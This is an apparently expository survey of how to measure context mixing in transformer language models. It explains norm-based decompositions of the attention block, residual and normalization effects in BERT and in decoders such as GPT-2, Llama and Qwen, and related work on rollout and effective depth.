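# Measuring how autoregressive language models mix context when residual connections are counted

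## How context mixing was measured in BERT, and how a decoder differs

A language model is a program that predicts words from the text around them, and it represents each word as a vector. Context mixing is the flow of information from other words into that vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks in which one mechanism, attention, moves information between words. To see which words a model draws on, researchers usually looked at its attention weights, which are easy to extract and plot. These weights leave out the residual connection, which carries each word's own vector around the attention mechanism and adds it to the mechanism's output. When researchers counted the residual connection at its true size, their estimate of the share of mixing in each layer of BERT, a widely studied model from 2018, fell from nearly everything to less than a fifth. Models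 that write text, from GPT-2 to Llama and Qwen, differ from BERT in ways that affect the measurement, so the BERT figure can't be assumed to apply to them.

### The parts of a transformer

Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing an attention mechanism followed by a feed-forward network. BERT-base, the standard size of BERT, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

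*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) defined attention as a weighted sum. To update token *i*, the mechanism computes a query from that token's vector, and a key and a value from the vector of every token it may use. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the key's dimension, gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, and combines their results.

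The feed-forward layer consists of two learned matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. It processes each position separately, so information moves from one token's vector to another's only through attention. A measure of context mixing therefore starts with attention.

A residual connection adds a component's input to its output, so attention's output is added to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Layer normalization then keeps the numbers in a workable range. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. In the original transformer and in BERT, normalization comes after the addition, which is called post-LN. Attention, the residual connection and layer normalization together make up the attention block.

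After the last layer, one more matrix converts the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). A softmax then turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

The 2017 transformer was a translation system with two halves, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. BERT keeps only the encoder, in which every token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it. During training, the model has to predict 15% of the tokens, most of which are replaced with a placeholder (*BERT*, 2018). GPT-2 and its successors keep the decoder, in which a causal mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes their weights exactly zero, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Training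 requires the mask because the model learns to predict the next token at every position at once, and without the mask each position could attend to the token it has to predict. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the decoder has become the dominant design for large language models.

### Splitting the attention block by source token

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) wrote the output of BERT's whole attention block as a sum of vectors, one from each source token. They measured each token's contribution by the length of its vector. They had introduced this norm-based analysis a year earlier for attention alone.

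Attention already has the right form. Let $x_i$ be the vector of token $i$ as it enters the block, $\alpha^{h}_{i,j}$ the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ in updating token $i$, and $f^{h}(x) = (xW^{h}_V + b^{h}_V)W^{h}_O$ the transformation that head $h$ applies to every vector before weighting it. Then

$$\mathrm{ATTN}(x_i) = \sum_{j}\sum_{h} \alpha^{h}_{i,j}\, f^{h}(x_j).$$

The residual connection adds $x_i$, which belongs to token $i$ and needs no splitting. Normalization is more awkward, because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on all the contributions together. But the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, and the standard deviation, whatever it turns out to be, is a single number that can divide every part in turn. If $y = \sum_k y_k$ is the vector that enters normalization, with mean $m$, standard deviation $s$, learned scale $\gamma$ and learned offset $\beta$,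 then

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_k g_y(y_k) + \beta, \qquad g_y(y_k) = \frac{y_k - m(y_k)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The divisor is $s(y)$, the standard deviation of the complete vector, and not that of the part. Kobayashi and colleagues call this the "distributive law" of layer normalization. Putting the pieces together gives

$$\tilde{x}_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} g_y\Big(\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{i,j} f^{h}(x_j)\Big)}_{\text{from other tokens}} + \underbrace{g_y\Big(\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{i,i} f^{h}(x_i)\Big) + g_y(x_i)}_{\text{from the token itself}} + \beta.$$

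This account is exact for one run of the model on one text. It does not predict what would happen with a different text, because replacing one token also changes the attention weights and $s(y)$.

Writing $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}$ for the first group and $\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}$ for the second, the context-mixing ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\|}{\|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow \text{context}}\| + \|\tilde{x}_{i \leftarrow i}\|}.$$

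The ratio excludes the offset $\beta$ because it does not come from any token. The numerator is the length of the summed context contributions, so if two tokens' contributions point in opposite directions, they cancel and add little to it, even when both are long.

A two-dimensional example without normalization shows how the residual connection changes the ratio. Suppose the other tokens together contribute (0, 1), attention to the token itself contributes (0.5, 0), and the residual connection carries (4, 0). An analysis of attention alone compares a context part of length 1 with an own part of length 0.5, which gives a ratio of 1/1.5, or 67%. Including the residual connection changes the own part to (4.5, 0) and lowers the ratio to 1/5.5, or 18%, although attention is the same in both calculations.

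Normalization can change the ratio again through the subtraction of means and the learned scale $\gamma$. These can shrink the directions in which the context part lies more than they shrink other directions. Division by $s(y)$ scales both parts equally, so it cancels out of the ratio.

### What the encoders showed

Kobayashi and colleagues analyzed 32 masked language models: BERT in five sizes, 25 more copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind. Their main text sample was 992 Wikipedia passages averaging 122 tokens. They computed the ratio in five ways for comparison, and the average ratio depends heavily on what the calculation includes.

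| What the ratio counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention, by vector length | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with a fixed half share for the residual | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Attention and residual, by vector length | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Whole block, including normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The middle row follows Abnar and Zuidema (2020), who recognized in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* that the residual connection matters and gave it the same weight as attention. Equal weighting caps the ratio at 50% for any model. The residual vector was much longer than the attention output, which accounts for most of the fall in the ratio. Normalization lowers it by only another 3.5 points in BERT-base.

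The average mixing ratio is stable across training seeds and texts. The 25 reseeded copies of BERT-base averaged 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the original model averaged between 18.3% and 18.6% on three other collections of text. The ratio varies much more between individual tokens, from 1.3% to 61.3% on the Wikipedia passages. Early layers mix context more than late ones.

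Kobayashi and colleagues gave two possible reasons why the attention output is so short. The first is that the value and output matrices shrink vectors. They estimated how much these matrices stretch or shrink a random vector, assuming for simplicity that all heads share the same weights. The factor was 0.88 in BERT-base and 0.80 in BERT-large, against 1.86 in BERT-tiny. This fits the mixing ratios, which are 37% in the two-layer BERT-tiny and 15% in the 24-layer BERT-large. The second reason, from their earlier work, is that heads tend to put large weights on frequent tokens whose transformed vectors are short, so much of the attention weight adds little to the output. RoBERTa fits the first explanation less well, because the matrices in RoBERTa-base stretch vectors by 1.30, yet it mixes less than BERT-base. RoBERTa also doesn't mix less as it gets deeper, since the 24-layer RoBERTa-large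 has a mixing ratio of 19.7%, higher than the 12-layer version.

Kobayashi and colleagues linked the low figures to how these models are trained. BERT learns to predict hidden tokens, correct tokens that were randomly replaced, and reproduce some that were left unchanged. In ordinary text, nearly every token is visible and fits its context, so the right output at most positions is the input, and a block can mostly pass the vector along. The unchanged tokens that BERT is trained to reproduce make up only about 1.5% of the text, but they aren't marked, so the model has to be ready to reproduce any visible token. The hidden tokens provide some evidence for this explanation. Their own vectors contain no information about the missing word, and their mixing ratio rises to 19–30% in the middle and later layers of BERT-base, compared with 15–20% overall in those layers.

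The low ratios may also explain why several groups had earlier been able to replace the learned patterns of many attention heads with uniform weights and lose almost no performance. If the rest of the block dilutes what attention contributes, damage to attention should often have little effect on performance. This explanation is plausible but has not been demonstrated, because a short vector can still change a prediction.

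The 18.8% ratio describes one block, and BERT-base has twelve. If each block kept 81.2% of what it received from the token itself, about 8% would be left on the straight path after twelve blocks. The same rough calculation, using each model's own ratio, leaves 39% in two-layer BERT-tiny and 2% in BERT-large, so BERT-large may well mix most overall even though it mixes least per block. Rollout, a method from Abnar and Zuidema, does this calculation properly by putting each layer's contributions from every token to every other into a matrix and multiplying the matrices, from the first layer up. Each entry of the product estimates how much of one input token reaches one position in a later layer, summed over all routes between them.

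### Why the figures may not carry over

Kobayashi and colleagues confined their experiments to masked models and left other arrangements of normalization for later. The causal mask is the most visible thing that changes in a decoder. In BERT every token of a 122-token passage has 121 others to draw on. In a decoder the first token has none, so its ratio is zero by definition, the second has one, and only the last has the full passage. An average over positions therefore combines cases that are not alike, and it will depend on how long the texts are. (Rollout has a related difficulty: Abnar and Zuidema warned that under a causal mask it favours the opening tokens.)

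The position of normalization also differs. BERT computes LN(*f*(*x*) + *x*), while most later models compute *f*(LN(*x*)) + *x*, a form called pre-LN that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes as the current standard. Models switched for training reasons, since *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that with pre-LN the gradients neither explode nor vanish at the start of training. The switch affects the measurement because the residual connection now carries an unnormalized vector. BERT resets the scale of every vector after each block, but in a pre-LN model the running vector can grow or shrink from layer to layer relative to what attention adds, and the ratio changes with it.

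GPT-2 has this form, as does the Pythia family of open models, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Some recent models use other layouts. Among the 16 pretrained models in *LayerRoPE* (2026), Gemma 2 and GLM-4 normalize both the input and the output of each component, and OLMo 2 normalizes only the output, before the residual addition. An exact decomposition therefore has to follow each model's layout.

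The training objective may matter most. A decoder must turn the present token's vector into a prediction of the next token, so Kobayashi and colleagues' explanation of why BERT tends to preserve each token's information no longer applies. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained six-layer transformers on the same data from the same initial parameters, once to predict the next token and once to recover masked ones. They then estimated how much information each layer's vectors retained about the input token. In the next-token model, this information declined from the bottom layer to the top. In the masked model, it declined and then rose again in the top two layers, as the model reconstructed the token. The comparison varies the attention mask as well as the objective, because the next-token model could use only the text to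 the left, but the difference in the top layers is what one would expect from the objectives.

That evidence suggests a decoder should mix more than BERT, but the residual connection still carries the present token forward at every layer. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) found that this token stays recognizable through many layers. They decoded the intermediate vectors of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, as if each were the final one, and counted how often the present or the next token appeared among the top five candidates. Over 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the next token became the more frequent of the two only around layer 17 of 26. A similar shift occurred at other depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

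Lys and colleagues also tried weakening the residual path while training a small GPT-2-style model. A version that learned where to weaken the path outperformed the ordinary model by 0.3 to 0.8 points on four text datasets, but removing the path made training worse. This suggests that the current token's vector hinders the model somewhat, but that a decoder still needs the connection that carries it.

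A decoder doesn't necessarily need context to move from representing the present token to predicting the next one. After "Los", the next word is very often "Angeles", whatever came before, and a feed-forward layer can make that change using only the vector at that position. A decoder could therefore transform its tokens thoroughly and still show a low context-mixing ratio in its attention blocks.

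## Rewriting the attention-block measure for GPT-2, Llama and Qwen

GPT-2, Llama and Qwen normalize before attention rather than after the residual addition, so the BERT formula doesn't describe what they compute. The formula for these models is equally exact and has simpler algebra.

### The pre-LN formula

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, derived the attention part and used it on GPT-2 and on OPT and BLOOM, two other families of open decoders. With the residual included, and in the same notation as for BERT, the output of the block at position $i$ is

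$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \sum_{j \le i}\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{i,j}\,\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_j)W^{h}_V + b^{h}_V\big)W^{h}_O + b_O.$$

The first term is the residual. The causal mask limits the sum to positions up to $i$, and $b_V$ and $b_O$ are biases, learned vectors that the model adds whatever the text. The next step is to separate the part of the normalized vector that depends on the token from the part that doesn't:

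$$\mathrm{LN}(x_j) = n_j + \beta, \qquad n_j = \frac{x_j - m(x_j)}{s(x_j)} \odot \gamma.$$

Each head turns $n_j$ into $n_j W^{h}_V W^{h}_O$. It turns the offset $\beta$ and the value bias into a constant vector, $\theta^{h} = (\beta W^{h}_V + b^{h}_V)W^{h}_O$. A head's attention weights add up to one, so it contributes exactly one $\theta^{h}$ to the output however it distributes them. Collecting the terms gives

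$$\tilde{x}_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j<i}\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{i,j}\, n_j W^{h}_V W^{h}_O}_{\text{from earlier tokens}} + \underbrace{x_i + \sum_h \alpha^{h}_{i,i}\, n_i W^{h}_V W^{h}_O}_{\text{from the token itself}} + \underbrace{\sum_h \theta^{h} + b_O}_{\text{constant}}.$$

The context-mixing ratio compares the lengths of the first two groups, as before, and leaves out the constant. The model normalizes each vector before mixing, so the "distributive law" needed for BERT is unnecessary.

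The two formulas differ mainly in how they divide by standard deviations. In BERT, all terms share one divisor, which cancels out of the ratio. In GPT-2, each attention term is divided by $s(x_j)$, the standard deviation of the source token's own vector, while the residual is not divided, so the standard deviations don't cancel. Making $x_i$ ten times as long would leave attention's output almost unchanged, because normalization removes the factor of ten, but the residual would be ten times as long.

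Researchers also have to decide where to count the biases. Ferrando and colleagues leave $\alpha^{h}_{i,j}\theta^{h}$ with source token $j$, much as Kobayashi and colleagues did with the value bias in their BERT formula. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) later moved the value and output biases into a separate vector that belongs to no token. The grouping above does the same. The choice can change the ratio. If a head gives 90% of its weight to earlier tokens, the older convention counts 90% of $\theta^{h}$ as context, although that vector is the same in every text.

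### Position and depth

The first position's ratio of zero has little effect on the average for a long text, but the positions just after it also have few tokens to draw on. If a decoder spread its attention evenly over all the tokens it may use, the average share of attention weight on other tokens would be 71% in ten-token texts and 96% in texts of 122 tokens, the average length in the BERT study. For an encoder, the same even spread would give 90% and 99%. Part of any gap between GPT-2 and BERT could therefore come from the mask and the length of the texts. A fair comparison would give the ratio position by position, or at least match text lengths and leave out the opening tokens.

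A separate problem is that the ratio can fall in later layers just because the residual has grown. In the two-dimensional example for BERT, a residual of length 4 gave a ratio of 1/5.5, or 18%. If the residual grows to 40 in a late layer of a decoder while attention's output vectors stay the same, the ratio falls to 1/41.5, or 2.4%. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) points out that every component in a pre-LN model only adds to the residual stream, so one would expect the residual to grow. *Residual stream norms grow exponentially* reports exponential growth across the layers of GPT-2 XL.

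The 2.4% is at least partly meaningful, because the next component normalizes the whole sum before using it, so attention's latest addition is a small part of what that component receives. But the measure covers one block at a time and assigns all of $x_i$ to token $i$ itself, including what earlier layers brought in from other tokens. A vector near the top of the stack can therefore have a low ratio and still consist largely of context.

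### A first application to GPT-2

Research on human reading brought the norm-based analysis to GPT-2. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, built on the idea that attention resembles the retrieval of earlier words from memory. If so, readers should slow down where GPT-2's attention is spread over many words or shifts abruptly from one set of words to another.

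They calculated attention patterns in three ways. The simplest used the raw attention weights. Another multiplied each weight by the length of the source token's transformed vector and rescaled the results to add up to one. The most complete version also included the residual connection and layer normalization. Because Oh and Schuler wanted a separate pattern for each head, they had to divide the residual among the heads, and they gave each of the $H$ heads an equal part. Leaving aside the offset of the final normalization, the weight of token $j$ for head $h$ is proportional to the length of

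$$g\Big(\alpha^{h}_{i,j}\, f^{h}(\mathrm{LN}(x_j)) + \tfrac{1}{H}\,x_i\,[\,j=i\,]\Big),$$

where $f^{h}$ applies the head's value and output matrices with their biases, and the bracket equals one at the token's own position and zero elsewhere.

The function $g$ is the linear part of a normalization, as in BERT, but from a different stage of the model. GPT-2 has no normalization between the residual addition and the end of the attention block, so Oh and Schuler used the next one, at the entrance to the feed-forward layer. Its divisor is the standard deviation of attention's output plus the residual. The calculation therefore has two kinds of divisor, one for each source token before attention and one for the complete sum afterwards. It measures the input to the feed-forward layer, whereas the pre-LN formula above measures the residual stream after attention. Both are exact, but they can give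 different ratios for the same block because the extra normalization subtracts means and rescales each entry.

The equal split is an assumption, since GPT-2 does not assign parts of the residual to particular heads. A head whose output vector has a very small norm will appear to preserve the current token almost perfectly, because its fixed share of the residual dominates. The mixing ratio does not need the split because it measures the whole block.

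Oh and Schuler analyzed only the top layer of GPT-2 Small. They reasoned that this layer produces the vector from which the model predicts, and that patterns in lower layers may be intermediate steps and harder to interpret. From each set of weights they calculated an entropy, which is high when a head spreads its weight evenly over earlier tokens. They divided the entropy by its maximum at each position, $\log_2(i-1)$, to correct for the growing number of earlier tokens. Without such adjustments, their regressions failed to converge properly. They also calculated three measures of how the weights change from one token to the next. The most successful was the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute changes in the weights.

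The reading data came from two collections. In Natural Stories, 181 people read ten stories totaling 10,245 words at their own pace, revealing one word at a time. In the Dundee corpus, an eye tracker recorded ten people as they read 67 newspaper editorials totaling 51,501 words. Oh and Schuler asked whether the attention measures improved a regression that already included word length, word position, word frequency and GPT-2's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word. They fitted the regressions on about half of the observations, chose the best entropy measure and the best distance measure on a quarter, and tested both on the rest. The table shows how many milliseconds a one-standard-deviation increase added to the predicted reading time.

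| Reading data | Attention measure | Its effect | Effect of surprisal in the same regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Entropy, by vector length | 6.87 ms | 2.56 ms |
| Natural Stories | Manhattan distance, with residual and normalization | 6.59 ms | 2.82 ms |
| Dundee | Entropy, by vector length | not significant | 4.22 ms |
| Dundee | Manhattan distance, with residual and normalization | 1.05 ms | 3.81 ms |

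On Natural Stories, both attention measures had more than twice the effect of surprisal. On Dundee, the entropy regression probably failed to converge, and the distance measure had a much smaller effect than surprisal. The distance measure may partly reflect sentence structure, since in both collections it averaged about 19 at nouns that end the subject of a sentence and about 16.5 at other nouns.

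Vector lengths generally improved the predictions over raw attention weights, but the three weightings differed little. For most measures, the versions correlated with each other above 0.85. The results don't favour counting the residual. The best entropy measure excludes the residual, and once that measure was in the regression for Natural Stories, adding the distance measure with the residual gave no significant improvement (p = 0.236). However, entropy is a poor test of the residual because Oh and Schuler calculated it over earlier tokens only, and the residual counts entirely toward the current token.

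A good fit to reading times shows that these quantities contain information about human processing difficulty that surprisal and word frequency miss, but not that a weighting correctly describes which tokens GPT-2 used. People may read differently from GPT-2, so a perfectly accurate account of the model could predict their reading times badly, and an inaccurate one could predict them well if its errors happened to track difficulty. For example, Oh and Schuler took surprisal from GPT-2 Small because earlier work had found that it fits reading times better than surprisal from the larger GPT-2 models, even though the larger models predict text better. To test whether a measure is right about the model, researchers have to change the model's input or internal state and see whether its output changes as the measure implies.

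### RMSNorm and shared heads

Llama and Qwen keep GPT-2's order of operations but change two of its parts. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) derives the decomposition for both model families.

The first change is RMSNorm, a simplified layer normalization that neither subtracts the mean nor adds an offset. It divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned scale:

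$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x_j) = \frac{x_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_j)} \odot \gamma, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x_j) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{k} x_{j,k}^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries.

The other change is that several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so each value matrix serves four heads, and in Qwen2-1.5B each serves six. The heads that share a value matrix still have their own attention weights and their own blocks of the output matrix, so their contributions differ. Liang and colleagues copy each shared value matrix once for every head that uses it, which restores one matrix per head on paper and leaves the calculation unchanged. With $\hat{W}^{h}_V$ for the copy that belongs to head $h$, the block becomes

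$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \sum_{j \le i}\sum_h \alpha^{h}_{i,j}\left(\frac{x_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_j)} \odot \gamma\right)\hat{W}^{h}_V W^{h}_O.$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ acts before the value matrix, as it must, because it scales the entries of $x_j$ one by one. Liang and colleagues write it in front of the sum over heads. Llama's attention has no biases, so the parts from earlier tokens and from the token itself make up the block's entire output. Qwen2 has a value bias, which the formula leaves out. As in GPT-2, this bias adds the same vector to the output whatever the text.

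Gemma 2 needs one more step because it also normalizes attention's output before adding it to the residual stream. All the attention terms at position $i$ therefore share a second divisor, the root mean square of attention's total output at that position, which doesn't apply to the residual. This normalization brings the weighted sum of the value vectors to a standard size regardless of their lengths, and a learned scale then sets how much attention adds to the residual stream.

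Liang and colleagues derived these formulas to compare their own method with two existing ones, the BERT decomposition of Kobayashi and colleagues and ALTI, a related method that combines contributions across layers. The original papers on both methods covered only encoders, and their formulas normalize after the residual addition. Applied to Llama, those formulas would feed unnormalized vectors into attention and divide the residual by a normalization factor that Llama doesn't apply to it.

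*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins, 2024) applied ALTI to Llama 2 7B before this derivation appeared, and also to Tower, a version of that model trained further for translation. Each prompt contained five sample translations and a new sentence to translate between English and German or Russian, in either direction. Earlier samples contributed more to the output than later ones. For German to English, the first sample contributed the most of the five in over 95% of cases in the models not trained on parallel texts. Some of this pattern may come from the method, because ALTI uses rollout, which tends to favour opening tokens under a causal mask. But position can't explain all of it, because a task description placed before the samples contributed very little.

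### Similar patterns across models

The main question for Liang and colleagues was whether different language models gather context from the same places. They began with a version of rollout that gives attention and the residual connection equal weight in each layer. With $A^{(l)}$ for the attention weights of layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ for the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, multiplying out the $N$ layers gives

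$$\prod_{l=1}^{N}\big(A^{(l)} + I\big) = I + \sum_{l} A^{(l)} + \sum_{l<m} A^{(m)}A^{(l)} + \dots$$

Each group of terms contains the paths with a given number of attention steps. First-order attention averages the paths with one step, so it equals the attention matrix averaged over the layers. Second-order attention averages the paths with two steps, and so on.

They tested six decoders from the Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families and six encoders from the BERT, RoBERTa and Electra families. They drew the matrices for 1,000 sentences as small images and trained an image classifier to identify the sentence from the images of four models. They then tested the classifier on images from a model of another family, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

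| Method | Qwen2-1.5B | Electra-base |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 27.9% | 13.6% |
| Decomposition of Kobayashi and colleagues | 18.5% | 55.2% |
| ALTI | 22.6% | 86.8% |
| First-order attention | 52.6% | 95.2% |
| Second-order attention | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| Third-order attention | 76.5% | 58.1% |

The models' attention patterns evidently have much in common, since a classifier trained without Qwen2's attention could identify three quarters of the sentences from Qwen2's third-order patterns. In a direct comparison of images from Qwen2-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, the closest match to a first-order image in another model came from the same sentence 83% to 96% of the time. The similarity disappeared when Liang and colleagues perturbed the models' parameters, so it depends on what the models learned.

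The shared patterns are partly grammatical. A separate network given only first-order attention predicted, with 63.6% accuracy for Qwen2-1.5B and 81.3% for BERT-base, which word each word grammatically depends on. Accuracy fell to 50.5% and 46.2% with full rollout.

Full rollout may do worse partly because it weights attention and the residual equally. In a 28-layer model such as Qwen2-1.5B, equal weighting makes paths with about 14 attention steps the most common. If attention instead supplied 18.8% of each block's output, as in BERT-base, the typical path would have about five attention steps, and full rollout would consist mostly of long paths that matter little in the actual model. This is only an illustration, because the 18.8% comes from an encoder.

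The low scores of the norm-based methods on Qwen2 do not show that they measure contributions badly. A method can describe each model correctly and still produce different images for different models, and Liang and colleagues suggest that these methods reflect more of what is particular to each model. When preparing the images, they also removed information that matters for context mixing by setting to zero any value more than three standard deviations above its row's mean. Where the residual is strong, the token's own entry may well be such a value, and without it the image no longer shows how much of the token the block preserved.

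### The missing table

No one appears to have published mixing ratios for a decoder that are comparable to the BERT and RoBERTa figures. The formulas have been available since 2023, but the studies that use them report other quantities. Ferrando and colleagues report contributions to logits, and Zaranis and colleagues report how much each part of a prompt contributes. The 2023 study by Kobayashi and colleagues comes closest because it decomposes GPT-2 and a small OPT model, but its main results describe how feed-forward layers and normalization change the ranking of contributions.

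Indirect evidence suggests that the size of the residual matters in decoders too. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) compares three kinds of rollout with the measured influence of tokens at different positions, across 30 combinations of model and dataset. It scores each rollout by its Wasserstein distance from the measured influence, which is how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other. Rollout from attention alone had an average distance of 0.62, and giving the residual a fixed share reduced this only to 0.60. Letting the balance between residual and attention vary by layer reduced it to 0.09.

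## How much attention adds in larger models, and how little the first token contributes

Measuring the length of attention's output is easier than splitting that output by source token, and researchers have done it for models far larger than those in the BERT study. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school mathematics problems. In each layer, they divided the length of attention's output by the length of the residual stream entering the layer, and they made a similar comparison for the feed-forward output. Both ratios stay fairly steady through the first half of the model, drop near the middle, more sharply for attention, and rise again only in the last few layers.

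This relative length also includes what attention takes from the current token, so it is not a context-mixing ratio. If all of attention's output came from earlier tokens, a relative length of 0.23 would correspond to a mixing ratio of 0.23/1.23, or about 19%, as in BERT-base. The more attention draws on the current token, the less closely the two numbers are related.

Some decline is expected as the residual stream grows, because before training all components produce outputs of about the same length. Training could offset this with larger weights in later layers, but developers usually apply weight decay, which penalizes large weights. This explains a gradual decline better than a sudden one at mid-depth.

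The direction of the outputs changes at about the same depth. Through much of the first half, a layer's output points partly against the residual stream, which suggests that the layer erases something. From the middle on, the output points partly along the stream and strengthens what is already there. The comparison doesn't detect anything new that a layer writes in an unrelated direction.

### Testing the late layers

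A short vector can still matter, so Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time and recorded how much the outputs of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half changed those outputs little, although it affected the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer. They then skipped layers only at positions up to a chosen point and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect on those tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

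The output of late layers at one token therefore has little effect on the tokens that follow. But attention in those layers could still be collecting information that earlier layers had written. To test this, Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's residual vector at a chosen layer with an average vector that contained nothing specific to that token. In an arithmetic problem, replacing the vector in the first half of the model changed the answer's probabilities, but replacing it in the second half hardly changed them. The model had apparently moved the information required for the answer from the earlier tokens by mid-depth. The boundary was less clear for a question that required two factual steps, and each test used a single prompt.

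Llama 3.1 8B and 405B show the same drop in relative length. Qwen 3 models keep their outputs more even across depth, and the 32B version differs from all the others. Its early layers seem to process each token largely independently. It starts to combine information across tokens only around layer 40, where a single layer moves most of that information. Averaging the mixing ratio over all layers would hide this pattern.

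### Model size and effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang applied these methods to Qwen-2.5 models of four sizes in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025). Effective depth is the layer at which a model appears to stop building new features and start refining its prediction. One criterion is the layer where the outputs switch from opposing the residual stream to reinforcing it. For another, they decode each layer's vector as if it were the final one and find the layer where the decoded prediction's distance from the final prediction has fallen below half its maximum. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned models, with layers numbered from zero and the share of total depth in brackets. HellaSwag tests everyday language understanding, and GSM8K is the set of mathematics problems used for Llama.

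| Model | Layers | Change of direction, HellaSwag | Change of direction, GSM8K | Prediction distance halved, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 (61%) | 20 (75%) | 22 (82%) |
| 7B | 28 | 17 (64%) | 20 (75%) | 25 (93%) |
| 14B | 48 | 27 (58%) | 32 (69%) | 41 (88%) |
| 32B | 64 | 43 (69%) | 46 (73%) | 58 (92%) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the number of effective layers grows with model size while their share of total depth stays roughly stable. The two smallest models have the same number of layers, and their outputs change direction at almost the same point, although one has more than four times as many parameters. The number of layers seems to matter much more here than the model's width.

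The exact figures deserve little weight because they vary with the criterion and the dataset. For the instruction-tuned 7B model on HellaSwag, the outputs change direction at 64% of total depth, but the prediction criterion gives 93%. For a 1.5B model trained on long reasoning, the prediction criterion gives layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on two other datasets. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. Effective depth also describes whole layers, including their feed-forward parts, so it can't measure how much context a model has mixed in.

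### Mixing per layer and over the whole model

Deeper models may do much the same computation in smaller steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors in each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those in each layer of the 1.5B model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. They tested only this pair of models, but the result fits the pattern in BERT, where the larger versions mix context less in each block.

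A low ratio per layer in a large model is not evidence that it uses context less, because a deeper model that spreads the same mixing over more layers has a lower ratio in each. By the rough calculation used above for BERT, 28 layers that each take 10% of their output from other tokens leave about 5% on the straight path from the original token. With 64 layers, a ratio of only 4.5% per layer leaves the same 5%.

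One might try to measure the accumulated context by subtracting a token's initial vector, or embedding, from its vector in a later layer, as Balogh (2026) did for GPT-2 Medium in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*. The embedding, including its position code, has a length of about 3.1. The remainder, which Balogh calls the contextual contribution, grows in length from 6.3 in layer 1 to 9.7 in layer 23.

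These numbers don't separate the contribution of context from that of the token. The remainder contains everything the model has added since the embedding, including what attention took from the token itself and what feed-forward layers computed from that token alone. The first token in a text has no context, yet by this definition it would have a large contextual contribution.

Normalization makes the numbers even harder to interpret. Balogh says the feed-forward inputs were collected after layer normalization. If the lengths come from those vectors, the calculation subtracts an unnormalized embedding from a normalized sum, and the remainder is not part of the residual stream. This could explain why the remainder grows so modestly while the residual stream of GPT-2 XL grows exponentially.

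Balogh also found that the remainder points partly away from the embedding, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35, and suggested that context overwrites the token's identity. But even if the feed-forward input were at right angles to the embedding, subtracting the embedding would produce a similarity of −3.1/9.7, or −0.32, in layer 23. The measured value suggests that little of the embedding is left in its original direction, but feed-forward layers could have removed it as easily as context could.

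### Attention sinks

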